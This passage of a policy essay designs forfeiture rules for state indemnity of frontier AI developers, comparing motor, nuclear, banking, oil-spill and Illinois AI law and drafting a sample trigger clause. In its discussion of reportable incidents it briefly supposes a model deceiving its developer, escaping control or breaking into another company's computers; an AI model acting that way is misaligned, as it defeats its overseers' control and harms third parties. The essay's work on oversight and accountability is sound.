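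The insurer's argument failed. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which compensates the victims of uninsured drivers, says the ruling bars national laws that deny victims compensation because the policyholder misrepresented the facts. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse*, the court ruled in 2024 that an insurer must pay even a victim who made the false declaration, unless that person is abusing their rights.

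British law did not meet this standard at the time. Under the old section 152(2), an insurer could escape paying a victim if a court declared that it had the right to avoid the policy because of a false statement or a concealed fact. The insurer could start the action for that declaration up to three months after the victim sued. The Court of Appeal's *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022) describes an insurer that obtained its declaration after the accident. It therefore owed nothing toward any damages Mr. Colley might win, and he ended up in litigation with the Bureau instead.

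*The Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* closed this route from November 1, 2019, except for insurers that had already used it. Under the Act's amended *Part VI Third-Party Liabilities*, an insurer can still drop a dishonest customer, but it avoids paying victims only if it obtained its declaration before the accident.

Motor law also limits who counts as a protected victim and how much victims receive, and an AI statute could copy some of these limits.

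- A passenger who knowingly got into a stolen vehicle can lose the right to payment. The AI equivalent might be a company that deploys a model after the state has publicly ended the developer's coverage.
- Under the British Act, the insurer pays judgments for death and injury in full, but in the 2020 version of the text it pays no more than £1.2 million for property damage from one accident. A backstop could likewise pay for injuries in full and put a ceiling on business losses, which might make up most of the bill after a large cyberattack.
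- The victim has to tell the insurer about the lawsuit no later than seven days after it begins. A deadline that short would be harsh after an AI disaster, when people may not know for months which model was involved.

The separation fails when the victim and the policyholder are the same person. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (Emiliou, 2026) advises the EU court on such a case from Italy. In 1998 a man died as a passenger on his own motorcycle, which was approved for only one person. His insurer had to compensate his relatives because they were victims. It then demanded the money back from them because they had inherited his debts, and an Italian appeal court ordered them to repay. Italy's highest civil court suspects that this defeats the purpose of the EU rule, but the relatives raised the point very late in the proceedings.

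An AI statute would face the same difficulty with a developer's employees, its major shareholders, and companies that helped to build the system. It would be sensible to compensate people for their injuries whatever their connection to the developer, but to exclude the financial losses of the firm and those who control it.

Motor insurance is strong evidence that courts can apply these rules routinely, but much weaker evidence that a government would hold the developer to its obligations. A motor insurer that pursues a dishonest driver risks little more than its legal fees, while the government may depend on the developer for years. Insurers can also spread unrecovered losses across millions of premiums, and there is no comparable pool of AI developers.

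### Nuclear indemnity protects the wrongdoer too

Nuclear law protects victims in much the same way but mostly leaves out the penalty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission signs a standard agreement with reactor operators, published in the online US federal regulations (eCFR) as *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*. Under Article III, paragraph 7, the Commission's obligations continue even if the operator fails to meet its own obligations under the agreement or goes bankrupt. The one exception is payment for damage to the operator's own property.

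This is good for victims, but it also preserves the operator's protection against their claims. The Commission promises to indemnify the operator along with anyone else who may be liable, and paragraph 7 keeps that whole promise in force. The operator's obligations under the indemnity agreement are also mostly to maintain insurance and pay fees, so breaking a safety rule may not breach the agreement. An AI statute that copied paragraph 7 would protect victims but impose almost no penalty on the developer.

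The agreement's rules for the industry pool come closer to a forfeiture that still protects victims. If an operator doesn't pay its share, the Commission may pay it and then has the right to recover the amount from the operator. But the Commission can recover only the missing contribution, not the rest of the damage.

The promise also provides less money than its wording suggests. The Commission's total payments for one accident are capped at the lower of $500 million and $560 million minus the cover that the operator must carry. For a large reactor, that cover now exceeds $15 billion according to the NRC, so the Commission would pay nothing. Paragraph 7 still matters for smaller reactors, where the required cover is lower. As private cover grew, an AI statute with a fixed dollar ceiling could become ineffective in the same way.

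The Energy Department's indemnity for the contractors that run its nuclear sites is larger and firmer. According to the department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), it applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct. The department argues that this spares injured people from having to sue several defendants, reduces duplicate litigation and speeds up payment.

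Several features of that scheme would help someone drafting an AI indemnity law. The cover exists by law even if an official forgets to include the indemnity clause in a contract, so that mistake cannot defeat a victim's claim. The department may also commit money before Congress has appropriated it, so victims need not wait for a vote.

The cover extends to anyone who may be liable, including companies with no contract with the department. In 1957 the Senate discussed the example of a plane that crashes into a reactor because the airline maintained an engine badly. The cover would protect the airline as well as the public. After an AI disaster, the hospital that used the model or the company that rented out the computers might be liable alongside the developer. A forfeiture clause should therefore withdraw protection only from the firm that broke the condition, so that a hospital doesn't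 lose its cover because a developer secretly skipped a test.

The NRC's agreement also makes it easier to separate payment from blame. After an accident that the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," the operator waives several defenses, including that it was not negligent, so victims can collect without proving fault. Under a similar rule in an AI statute, victims could collect in the first year while officials took longer to decide whether the developer had broken a condition.

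The department is not a neutral judge of its own scheme, because it depends on the contractors it protects. It asked Congress to keep the indemnity without substantial change, and Congress has declined to penalize these contractors through their indemnity. Nuclear practice therefore supports paying victims after misconduct, but it provides no example of a contractor losing its protection.

### Silicon Valley Bank

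Banking offers an example of a government paying victims while a company's owners lost everything. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after its customers, many of them technology start-ups, rushed to withdraw their money. Federal insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, which left more than 90 percent of the bank's deposits by value uninsured. Two days after California regulators closed the bank, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that every depositor would get all their money back. Shareholders and some unsecured creditors got no protection, and the bank's senior managers lost their jobs. The agencies said that a special levy on other banks would cover any loss to the insurance fund from paying the uninsured depositors.

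The $250,000 limit on insured deposits was meant to make large depositors choose their bank carefully, because they would lose money if it was badly run and failed. Regulators dropped that threat within a weekend because start-ups would otherwise have been unable to pay their staff, and the panic might have spread to other banks. The shareholders still bore their losses. Since the depositors were protected, nobody could argue that rescuing the shareholders was the only way to protect ordinary businesses.

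The bank's operations also continued after its owners lost their stake. First Citizens, a competitor, bought its deposits and loans about two weeks later. In the invented case, the firm's survival was worth 60 to the government. If new owners could preserve three quarters of that value, the government would lose only 15 by taking everything from the old owners, and it would gain 70. A government is more likely to punish a developer's shareholders if it can do so without shutting down the models.

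Letting Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lose their money was easier than withdrawing an AI developer's indemnity would be. The shareholders lost their money because the bank failed, so nobody had to prove that it had broken a safety condition, and officials would have had to take an extra step to save them. After an AI disaster, the developer would stay protected unless officials declared a breach and defended that decision in court. Silicon Valley Bank was also only the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States and had plenty of competitors.

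### The bill, the missing assets and the bystanders

In the invented case, the state still pays 150 after the forfeiture, but under simple withdrawal the government backs down and pays 190. A finance ministry might prefer simple withdrawal because the rule says the state pays nothing, but that outcome is unlikely. The depositors of Silicon Valley Bank had no legal right to anything above the deposit insurance limit, and they were paid within days.

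The state can reduce the bill beforehand by charging fees, requiring a larger retention or capping business losses. It can also pass part of the bill to other developers after the event, as the levy did for banks. In the invented case, a waiver adds 40 to what somebody else has to pay, so rival developers who expected to share that cost would have a reason to demand enforcement. However, a levy of this size could also push a weaker developer into financial trouble.

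Guaranteed payment also makes customers less careful. A bank that builds its payment system on a model can check the developer's safety record first, but it will ask fewer questions if the state covers all of its losses. A bystander whose power goes out after an AI-assisted attack had no chance to check. It would be reasonable to pay bystanders in full and make large business customers bear a share of their own losses.

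A developer might also move some of its assets out of reach before a disaster. Suppose it reduces them from 50 to 30. The state's saving from withdrawing indemnity then falls from 40 to 20. Adding 30 for deterrence brings the total benefit to 50, which is less than the 60 that the firm is worth, so the government grants a waiver. Victims are still paid in full, but the state bears more of the cost. The government breaks even when the developer has assets of 40, so the developer needs to move only slightly more than 10 to get the waiver.

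The deterrent also weakens. With only 30 to lose, the developer runs the safety test only if it thinks the government is at least 70 percent likely to enforce, up from 35 percent. With less than 24 to lose, it skips the test even if it is certain that the government will enforce. Paying victims does nothing to solve this problem, so a capital requirement matters as much here as under simple withdrawal.

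The punishment also falls on people who did not choose to take the risk. The developer owes money to lenders, chip suppliers and data centers, and its staff depend on it for wages. Suppose it owes these creditors 25, and their claims rank equally with the 200 of harm. Its 50 then has to cover 225 of claims, so claimants get about 22 cents on the dollar. The state saves about 34 instead of 40, still just enough for it to enforce. But the creditors lose about 19, and if the government counted that as a further cost, it would back down. If the creditors had to be paid in full first, the state would save only 15, and it would back down even if it ignored their lobbying.

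I would have more sympathy for the lenders if they had no say in the matter.

Unlike victims, lenders can study the developer before they lend, charge more for the risk, and insist on seeing its audit results. A lender that fears the developer will forfeit its indemnity has a reason to ask whether the company ran its tests, which adds to the pressure on the developer before anything goes wrong.

Employees' losses are harder to dismiss, because most employees had no part in the breach. A statute can put unpaid wages ahead of the state's claim at little cost, since a few weeks of pay is small next to $50 billion. Employees' shares may be worth far more to them than their wages, but a statute cannot protect those shares without also sparing the owners whom the forfeiture is meant to punish.

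## Choosing which safety breaches count and how they are proved

A forfeiture worth tens of billions of dollars needs a precise trigger. If a statute only required a developer to act responsibly, lawyers could argue about any case for years, and officials who wanted to avoid a dispute could decide that the developer had been responsible enough.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires audits, disclosure and adherence to a safety framework. These are the usual conditions for an AI backstop, but Illinois imposes them without offering indemnity in return. The Act's main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first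 state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audit and framework duties start a year later, so it offers concrete wording but no record of enforcement.

### What a breach of each condition looks like

An audit breach is obvious when the developer hires no auditor, because the Act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and anyone can notice if nothing appears. It is harder to catch a developer that hires an auditor but withholds important documents, since only the auditor or an employee is likely to notice.

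The Act sensibly bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. For security reasons, the developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. That is understandable when the documents describe how to steal a valuable model, but an auditor without notes may struggle to prove two years later what it saw. The Act entitles the state only to a redacted report, but a government that might withdraw $40 billion of protection should require the full report.

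A developer could pass these audits without its model being safe, because the auditor checks only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act and its own framework. A developer with an undemanding framework can pass every year.

A large developer has several disclosure duties. Before releasing a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

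A developer can break these duties by filing late, filing a false report or not filing at all. Outsiders would notice a missing report only if they knew about the incident, which is more likely when the model has harmed someone else's systems than when it has misbehaved inside the company.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Any other event counts only if harm results from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property), or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers and did modest damage, the incident might not be reportable.

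The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that does not want to report can investigate slowly or have its staff call what they found an anomaly. Trout notes that critics of insurance as a form of regulation have found insurers encouraging customers to hide information or comply superficially to avoid liability. A government backstop could produce the same behavior.

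A developer breaks its framework when, for example, it skips a promised test or releases a model without the safeguards promised for that level of risk. Few people outside the company would see this, so enforcement depends on employees reporting it. The Act protects "covered employees," who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill's engrossed text, which predates final passage, leaves other employees to Illinois's general whistleblower law. An indemnity statute should protect anyone who works on the model, including contractors.

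A developer can also easily write a framework that it can't break. The Act requires the developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of unreleased models, but sets no minimum standard for them. A promise to consider appropriate testing is practically impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a named test before every release. Forfeiture would give developers more reason to be vague, because breaking any specific promise could lose them the indemnity. The state therefore has to write or approve a list of required safeguards before it makes the indemnity depend on the framework.

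The Act's penalties are small. According to the National Law Review, a developer that breaks the Act, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. In the invented case used so far, where the developer owns $50 billion and has a retention of $10 billion, forfeiture costs it $40 billion, 40,000 times the maximum first fine, so the same wording can't sensibly trigger both penalties.

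### Any violation, or only deliberate misconduct?

The broadest trigger would end the indemnity for any violation. Its advantage is that officials need to prove only that the violation happened. After a disaster, however, investigators who read every email and log file will probably find a late report or an incomplete form even at a careful company.

That weakens the incentive to be careful about important things. In the invented case, a safety test costs the developer $1 billion in delay and cuts the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 2 percent. Suppose that every developer has committed some minor violation, so that one that ran the test can lose its indemnity as well. Let c be the chance that a disaster leads to forfeiture. In billions of dollars, the developer compares

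- running the test: 1 + 0.02 × (10 + 40c)
- skipping the test: 0.05 × (10 + 40c).

The costs are equal when c is about 58 percent. If only a skipped test led to forfeiture, 35 percent would be enough. An any-violation rule therefore needs a more credible threat to produce the same care. It probably also makes the threat less credible, because few officials would want to ruin a company for filing a form late. The rule would also let a hostile government single out a company it disliked.

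The narrowest trigger is willful misconduct by senior managers. US agencies use it when they indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work under a 1958 law, Public Law 85-804. The standard contract clause, FAR 52.250-1, excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the contractor's "principal officials," meaning roughly the people who run the business, a whole plant or a major separate operation. In an AI company, a research lead who decided to skip a test might not count as a principal official.

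Even a contractor whose misconduct is proven loses only part of its indemnity. It is no longer indemnified against the government's own claims or for damage to the contractor's property, but the government still indemnifies it against claims by injured members of the public. The government also gives up the right to recover those payments by standing in the victims' place. Claims by the public would make up most of the liability in an AI disaster. Copying this clause would therefore protect a developer's shareholders even if the chief executive had knowingly ordered the release of a dangerous model.

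US commercial space launch law also uses the phrase "willful misconduct", with nearly the opposite result. The government can pay the part of third-party claims that exceeds the insurance a launch company must carry, up to a limit, if Congress provides the money. But it may not pay any part of a claim that results from the company's willful misconduct, which amounts to simple withdrawal of the indemnity. Anyone drafting AI indemnity terms who borrows the phrase therefore has to specify whose misconduct counts and which payments stop.

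A test based on what senior managers knew also gives them a reason to avoid learning about dangers. The engrossed Illinois bill partly addresses this by requiring large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director who had received three quarterly warnings would find it difficult to claim ignorance. Still, it would be better not to rely on proof of anyone's state of mind when a company has plainly skipped a required safeguard.

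### When a polluter loses its liability cap

The US Oil Pollution Act is a compromise between these extremes. It caps what a company must pay for an oil spill. Before adjustments for inflation, the cap is $950 per gross ton or $800,000, whichever is greater, for most vessels other than tankers, and $75 million plus the full cost of removing the oil for an offshore facility. Section 2704(c), printed in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, lifts the cap in two groups of circumstances.

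The company loses the cap if its gross negligence, willful misconduct, or violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation "proximately caused" the spill. Proximate cause is the legal test for whether a cause is close enough to the harm to make somebody responsible for it. The conduct of any employee, however junior, and of most contractors counts. An AI developer under the same rule couldn't avoid responsibility for its safety tests by hiring another firm to run them.

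The company also loses the cap if it fails to report a spill it knew or had reason to know about, fails to cooperate reasonably in the cleanup, or disobeys certain official orders without good reason. This applies even if the failure did not cause the spill.

The National Pollution Funds Center, a Coast Guard office, decides many of these cases. A company or its insurer usually pays for the cleanup and then asks the Center to reimburse what it spent above the cap. The Center doesn't appear to publish how often it refuses the cap on each ground. Seven decisions give some idea of the pattern, with the Center refusing the cap in four and accepting it in three.

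| Ground for lifting the cap | Must it have caused the spill? | Refusals among the seven decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence or willful misconduct | Yes | Three, at least partly for gross negligence; a court later set one aside |
| Violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation | Yes | One |
| Failure to report, cooperate or obey an order | No | None |

Two of the gross negligence cases involved the barge Vengeance and the supply vessel Monarch. In the third, insurers challenged a 2008 refusal in *Great American Insurance Company et al v. United States of America* (2014), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The refusal over a regulation concerned Bean Dredging, which couldn't show it had complied with a specific rule. A court upheld that refusal in 2011.

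The National Pollution Funds Center does not automatically refuse the liability cap. It accepted the cap for the tug Powhatan and offered the claimants about $2.7 million. It also accepted the cap for the ship Peter Stuyvesant, although it found only about $57,000 of the costs eligible for repayment. In a claim for $10.9 million, the Center rejected the argument that an act of God or a third party was solely to blame, but kept the cap in place.

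Seven decisions are too few to give a reliable rate. The zero in the bottom row is especially weak evidence, because a company that hid a spill probably wouldn't ask the government for its money back. The refusals mostly involved modest sums, and the Center doesn't depend on barge operators for anything important. In 2014, a judge did find gross negligence in the far larger Deepwater Horizon case. The smaller cases are more useful for showing how an agency proves a breach.

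### The barge and its safety manual

The barge Vengeance sank in San Francisco Bay during a storm in April 2017. Its insurers asked the National Pollution Funds Center for $1.9 million back. The Center refused in its 2019 *Claim Determination* because the owner, Vortex Marine Construction, had probably been grossly negligent. Forecasters had predicted winds almost as strong as those that occurred. A tugboat captain told investigators that he had recommended moving the barge to a berth that Vortex was renting, and that nobody listened. One compartment had a pump in it, apparently because the compartment leaked, and its watertight hatch was probably open or missing.

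The National Pollution Funds Center treated breaches of the company's own safety manual as evidence of negligence. The manual required the crew to report serious damage and secure watertight compartments before heavy weather, and the owner had signed a statement accepting responsibility for following it. The Center reasoned that a series of negligent acts can add up to gross negligence, even if no single act is extreme. It refused the claim again on reconsideration.

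This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hold an AI developer to its framework. But the manual Vortex supplied had a revision date of August 2018, 16 months after the barge sank. The Center said it doubted the company's explanation that crews had replaced the manual's weather procedures with phone apps. If the state had held a dated copy from before the accident, there would have been less to dispute.

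The burden of proof also helped the National Pollution Funds Center. A company that wants reimbursement must show that the exceptions to the cap do not apply. It only has to show that this is more likely than not, and the Center doesn't demand detailed proof that it complied with regulations that have no apparent connection to the spill. On another claim, for about $1.76 million, the Center refused the cap because the claimants had not shown they were entitled to it.

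The words "gross negligence" caused more trouble. The Monarch sank after striking an oil platform in icy water off Alaska. In June 2014, the Center judged the captain grossly negligent and so refused to pay the vessel's insurer about $1.9 million. The insurer sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Water Quality Ins. Syndicate v. United States*). Montgomery McCracken's *National Pollution Funds Center Acted Arbitrarily and Capriciously When Denying Claim* (2017) explains that the judge set the refusal aside in December 2016 for two reasons. The Center had ignored findings by the Coast Guard's own investigators without giving a reason. It had also wrongly counted an extreme lack of care as gross negligence, while the judge required reckless, willful or wanton misconduct.

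Congress had never defined the term, so two and a half years after the refusal the parties were back where they started. In the 2019 Vengeance decision, the Center still used its own definition, but added that the claim would also fail under the judge's. An AI developer with $40 billion at stake would litigate much harder over an undefined term.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, a grossly negligent polluter loses its liability cap, but a guarantor, such as an insurer, can use the polluter's conduct as a defense only if that conduct was willful misconduct. An AI statute could do the same, so that a grossly negligent developer loses its indemnity but its private insurer still has to pay its share.

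### Why causation is hard to prove for AI

A skipped safety test leaves no physical evidence like the Vengeance's missing hatches, which investigators could photograph. To prove that skipping the test caused a disaster, they would have to show that it would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. They might also have to separate the model's contribution from those of a hacker who misused it and a hospital that ignored a warning. The developer holds most of the evidence and may have changed the model several times since the event.

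The ordinary standard of proof creates another difficulty. In the invented case, the test cuts the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 2 percent. If a developer skips it and disaster follows, there is a 60 percent chance (3 divided by 5) that the test would have prevented the disaster, so causation is more likely than not. If the test cut the chance only to 3 percent, that figure would fall to 40 percent, and the government would lose every case even though the test would have prevented two in five of the disasters.

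Under a strict causation rule, a developer could skip any single safeguard that cuts the risk by less than half and expect to keep its indemnity. Three safeguards that each cut the risk by 40 percent would together cut it by 78 percent if they worked independently. Investigators should be allowed to consider the breaches together, as the Center did with the Vengeance.

A presumption against the developer would help. Once officials prove a material breach, the developer would have to prove that the breach didn't cause the harm. This would be fair to the extent that the developer controlled the evidence and chose to skip the test that would have produced more of it. It would also remove the incentive to keep poor records.

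A presumption doesn't help when both sides accept the 40 percent figure, because there is then a 60 percent chance that the breach made no difference, and the developer wins. The presumption decides only the cases in which nobody can estimate that chance. To cover the others, the statute has to withdraw indemnity whenever following the rule would have materially reduced the chance of the harm. A developer would then lose its indemnity for skipping a test that would have cut the risk from 5 percent to 3 percent, but not for a breach that made almost no difference.

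Developers would object that they could lose $40 billion over a breach that probably changed nothing. That is a good reason to limit the rule to a short list of important safeguards. But the stricter standard would let a developer ignore those safeguards one at a time without consequence.

If an AI developer has kept the exact model and its logs, investigators can run the model thousands of times with and without a safeguard and measure the difference, whereas nobody in the barge case can repeat the storm of April 2017. This test works better for a missing filter than for human misuse, where investigators would have to guess how the person would have behaved. Preserving models and logs should therefore be a condition of the indemnity.

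The other remedy is to penalize concealment regardless of what caused the disaster, as the Oil Pollution Act does with failure to report. Officials then need to prove only what the developer knew and what it did with the information. The developer can't defend itself by citing uncertainty it created. Officials may also be more willing to enforce this rule, because if the developer lied, the agency has an excuse for having approved its framework.

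Concealment rules don't cover a developer that is openly reckless, or one that never looked for problems. The Oil Pollution Act partly covers deliberate ignorance, because its rule also applies to a company that had "reason to know" of the spill. An AI statute needs both the concealment rule and the presumption, because each covers developers the other would miss.

### Keeping developers willing to report

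Harsh penalties can also lead developers to hide breaches. Suppose the developer in the invented case releases a model and then discovers that a team skipped the safety test. It thinks that if a disaster happened, there would be a 50 percent chance that investigators would find the breach and the government would enforce the forfeiture.

If the developer says nothing, its expected loss is $1.5 billion. If it reports the breach and loses its indemnity for doing so, the loss is $2 billion even if it then runs the test at the same $1 billion cost, because it remains exposed to the full damages. It will therefore not report the breach. If it could report, run the test and keep its indemnity, the loss would be $1.2 billion, so it would report.

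A developer that promptly reports its own breach should therefore keep its indemnity, but within limits. Without them, a developer could knowingly release an untested model to beat a rival, report the breach the next day and remain indemnified.

- The developer has to report before it has reason to know about the harm. A confession after the disaster has started gives the state little chance to prevent anything.
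- It has to correct the problem by a deadline, which might mean withdrawing the model while it runs the test.
- There should be no protection if a senior manager authorized the breach. The willful-misconduct test is more useful here than as the main trigger, because the developer is asking for leniency and can be made to prove that its managers were not involved.

The developer can still pay an ordinary fine. A $1 million penalty, as in Illinois, is too small to deter a frontier developer from skipping a test, but it also won't discourage the developer from reporting that it did.

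Confidentiality may also help. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, so a developer can report without immediately informing journalists and competitors. But the public then can't easily tell whether officials acted on a report. Illinois will publish combined, anonymous information about incidents each year from 2029, which is a reasonable compromise for minor breaches but probably too little for serious ones. An independent inspector with access to the full file could check how the agency handled serious breaches.

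### Rewriting the framework

A developer can also avoid a breach by changing a rule before breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a version that dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the change was meant to avoid slowing the company down. Anthropic was free to make the change, and it published the new text. But if an indemnity had depended on compliance with whatever framework was in force, Anthropic could have removed one of the indemnity's conditions itself.

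The Illinois Act would allow the same thing. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which could be after the change has taken effect. The Act doesn't require anyone to find the justification convincing. The auditor would then presumably measure the developer against the weaker version.

The simplest solution is to fix the text on the date the state grants the indemnity. The developer files a copy with the agency, and that copy governs the indemnity until renewal, even if the developer publishes a different framework in the meantime. Under such a rule, Anthropic would not have committed a breach just by rewriting its policy. It would have risked losing the indemnity only if it had kept developing a model when the filed version required a pause.

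Fixing the text has a drawback because safety testing changes quickly. A test may become useless within months, and a new model may have a dangerous ability that the filed framework doesn't cover. A developer should be able to add safeguards immediately, but before removing or replacing one, it should need the agency's agreement that the new version protects the public at least as well. If the agency is slow, the developer will have to run some obsolete tests in the meantime, but that is a much smaller problem than letting it choose its own conditions after the government has promised to pay.

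The fixed period should also be short. A year would match the annual review that Illinois requires, and developers could have to file again whenever they released a new model.

### A sample trigger clause

The following clause combines these choices.

> A developer loses its right to indemnity for an incident if
>
> (a) it materially departed from one or more listed safeguards, in the version on file when indemnity for the model began, unless it proves that following them would not have materially reduced the chance of the harm; or
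>
> (b) anyone acting for it knowingly or recklessly withheld, falsified or destroyed information about the model that it had to keep or give to the auditor or the agency, whether or not this contributed to the harm.
>
> Neither paragraph applies to conduct that the developer reported within 72 hours of discovering it, before it had reason to know of the harm, and corrected by the agency's deadline, unless a senior manager authorized the conduct. This section does not affect any victim's right to payment.

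- *"its right to indemnity for an incident"* limits the forfeiture to the disaster in question. Whether the developer keeps its protection for other models is a separate decision.
- *"materially departed"* excludes late forms and trivial errors. The statute should give examples, such as releasing a model before completing a listed test, so that a court doesn't have to invent the meaning as it did with gross negligence.
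- *"one or more listed safeguards"* refers to a list that the agency has approved, which prevents the developer from protecting itself with vague promises. It also lets investigators add several breaches together.
- *"in the version on file when indemnity for the model began"* stops the developer from relying on a later rewrite. A replacement that the agency has approved would become part of the filed version.
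- *"unless it proves"* puts the burden on the developer once officials have shown the departure. The developer has to establish its case only on the balance of probabilities.
- *"materially reduced the chance of the harm"* avoids the 40 percent problem. A drafter who wanted more certainty could set a number, perhaps a reduction of a fifth, but nobody can yet measure most AI risks that precisely.
- *"anyone acting for it"* includes junior employees and contractors. An employee who deleted logs after a disaster could cost the company its indemnity, which is harsh, but otherwise managers could leave the deleting to someone junior.
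- *"knowingly or recklessly"* spares the developer that makes an honest mistake in a report. Illinois similarly excuses false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.
- *"had to keep or give to the auditor or the agency"* connects the audit and disclosure conditions to the forfeiture. Missing an audit rarely causes a disaster by itself, so the agency should deal with that by refusing to cover the next model.
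- *"whether or not this contributed to the harm"* copies the Oil Pollution Act's treatment of failure to report.
- *"within 72 hours of discovering it"* borrows the Illinois reporting period but applies it to breaches as well as incidents. The statute should count a developer as having discovered what a reasonable internal inquiry would have found, or it will have a reason to investigate slowly.
- *"a senior manager"* should mean anyone with authority to approve a release or overrule a safety test, whatever their title. The definition in FAR 52.250-1 is too narrow for a company in which a few researchers can make that decision.
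- *"does not affect any victim's right to payment"* rules out the result in launch law, where the company's misconduct stops the government from paying the people it injured.

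## Deciding when coverage ends and who may excuse a breach

An agency that discovers a skipped safety test before any harm occurs can end the developer's indemnity without leaving victims uncompensated. It has to show only that the developer didn't run the test, not that the test would have prevented a disaster. The company will also survive. In the invented case, where the developer owns $50 billion and has a retention of $10 billion, forfeiture after a $200 billion disaster would cost the company everything it owns. If the agency ends the indemnity before a disaster, the company loses no money immediately, although its lenders and customers may become nervous.

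The early decision is easier partly because the penalty is much smaller. Suppose the agency ends coverage only for the developer's next model, which the developer does test. That model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost the developer an extra $40 billion without indemnity, so the expected cost of losing coverage is $0.8 billion. Skipping the earlier test saved the developer a net $0.7 billion, so the threat would have made it run that test only if it thought the agency was at least 88 percent likely to find the breach and act. That threshold falls to 44 percent if the developer would lose coverage for its next two models, and to 35 percent, the same as for enforcement after a disaster, if it would lose coverage for the untested model itself.

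These figures assume that the developer can carry on without coverage, which a compulsory scheme would not allow.

Even if coverage ends early, models that the developer has already released keep running in hospitals and banks, and the harm they do may not appear for years. A model released without coverage can also injure people, and if it caused $200 billion of harm, the government would probably pay the victims despite having said it wouldn't. Ending coverage early therefore only postpones the problem, unless the statute bars the release of uncovered models or has the state pay victims and charge the developer for everything.

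### How a bank loses its deposit insurance

US banking law allows a regulator to end coverage while still protecting the people who relied on it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can terminate a bank's deposit insurance for unsafe practices or for breaking the law, after giving the bank notice and a chance for a hearing. Under section 1818(a)(7) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, money that was in the bank on the termination date, minus later withdrawals, stays insured for between six months and two years, as the FDIC's board decides. The bank must write to every depositor and keep paying for the insurance.

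Some banks can also leave the insurance system voluntarily on 90 days' notice, under the U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository institution*. The FDIC can issue a temporary order suspending insurance at a bank with no tangible capital left, according to PocketLaw's copy of the statute.

The FDIC hardly ever ends a bank's insurance against its will. The enforcement tables in the FDIC's *Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2024* list 51 terminations of insurance between 2021 and 2024, none of them involuntary, even though Silicon Valley Bank failed during that period. An announcement that a bank is about to lose its insurance could easily start a run, and regulators can fine a bank, restrict it or close it instead.

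The zero may mean that the threat is empty, or that banks correct their problems when the first letter arrives. Either way, I would not rely on an AI agency to end a developer's coverage if the agency had no milder penalty.

### Letting released models run off

In insurance, a *run-off* is a period in which old business stays covered but new business does not. An AI statute could use the same arrangement. If the agency ended a developer's coverage on July 1, 2028, with a six-month run-off, the developer's old business would stay covered until January 1, 2029, but any new business after July 1 would not be covered.

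| Model | Developer's own protection | Payment to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Released after July 1 | None | State pays, then claims it all from the developer |
| Released earlier, with every listed safeguard in place | Continues until December 31 | State pays the part above the retention |
| Released earlier, with a listed safeguard missing | Ends on July 1 | State pays, then claims it all from the developer |

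The bottom row is stricter than the banking rule because an indemnity protects the company that broke the condition, while deposit insurance protects depositors, who did nothing wrong. A company that kept its protection for six more months on a model it never tested would benefit from skipping the test.

After December 31, the developer has to withdraw its older models or bear their risks itself. The run-off should be long enough for a hospital to switch to another supplier. Six months is the minimum run-off for bank deposits, and it seems about right here too. Two years would be too long, because developers often replace a frontier model within a year. The developer should keep paying its fee and following the safety conditions throughout the run-off.

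A developer would have reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one. The deposit rule prevents the equivalent trick by fixing the balance on the termination date and only letting it fall. An AI statute could fix the model version and customer list on that date. The developer could still repair security flaws, but the run-off would not cover use added by retraining the model, giving it new tools or selling it to new customers.

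The indemnity needs a rule for harm that appears after coverage ends. Suppose a covered model writes faulty code for a power company in October 2028, coverage then ends, and the grid fails the following March. The developer is protected if coverage depends on when the model wrote the code, but not if it depends on when the harm occurs. The date of the model's action is the better test, because the developer can switch the model off before the run-off ends but can't take back work it has already delivered. The developer would have to keep logs that show the date, and should lose the benefit of the rule if it can't produce them.

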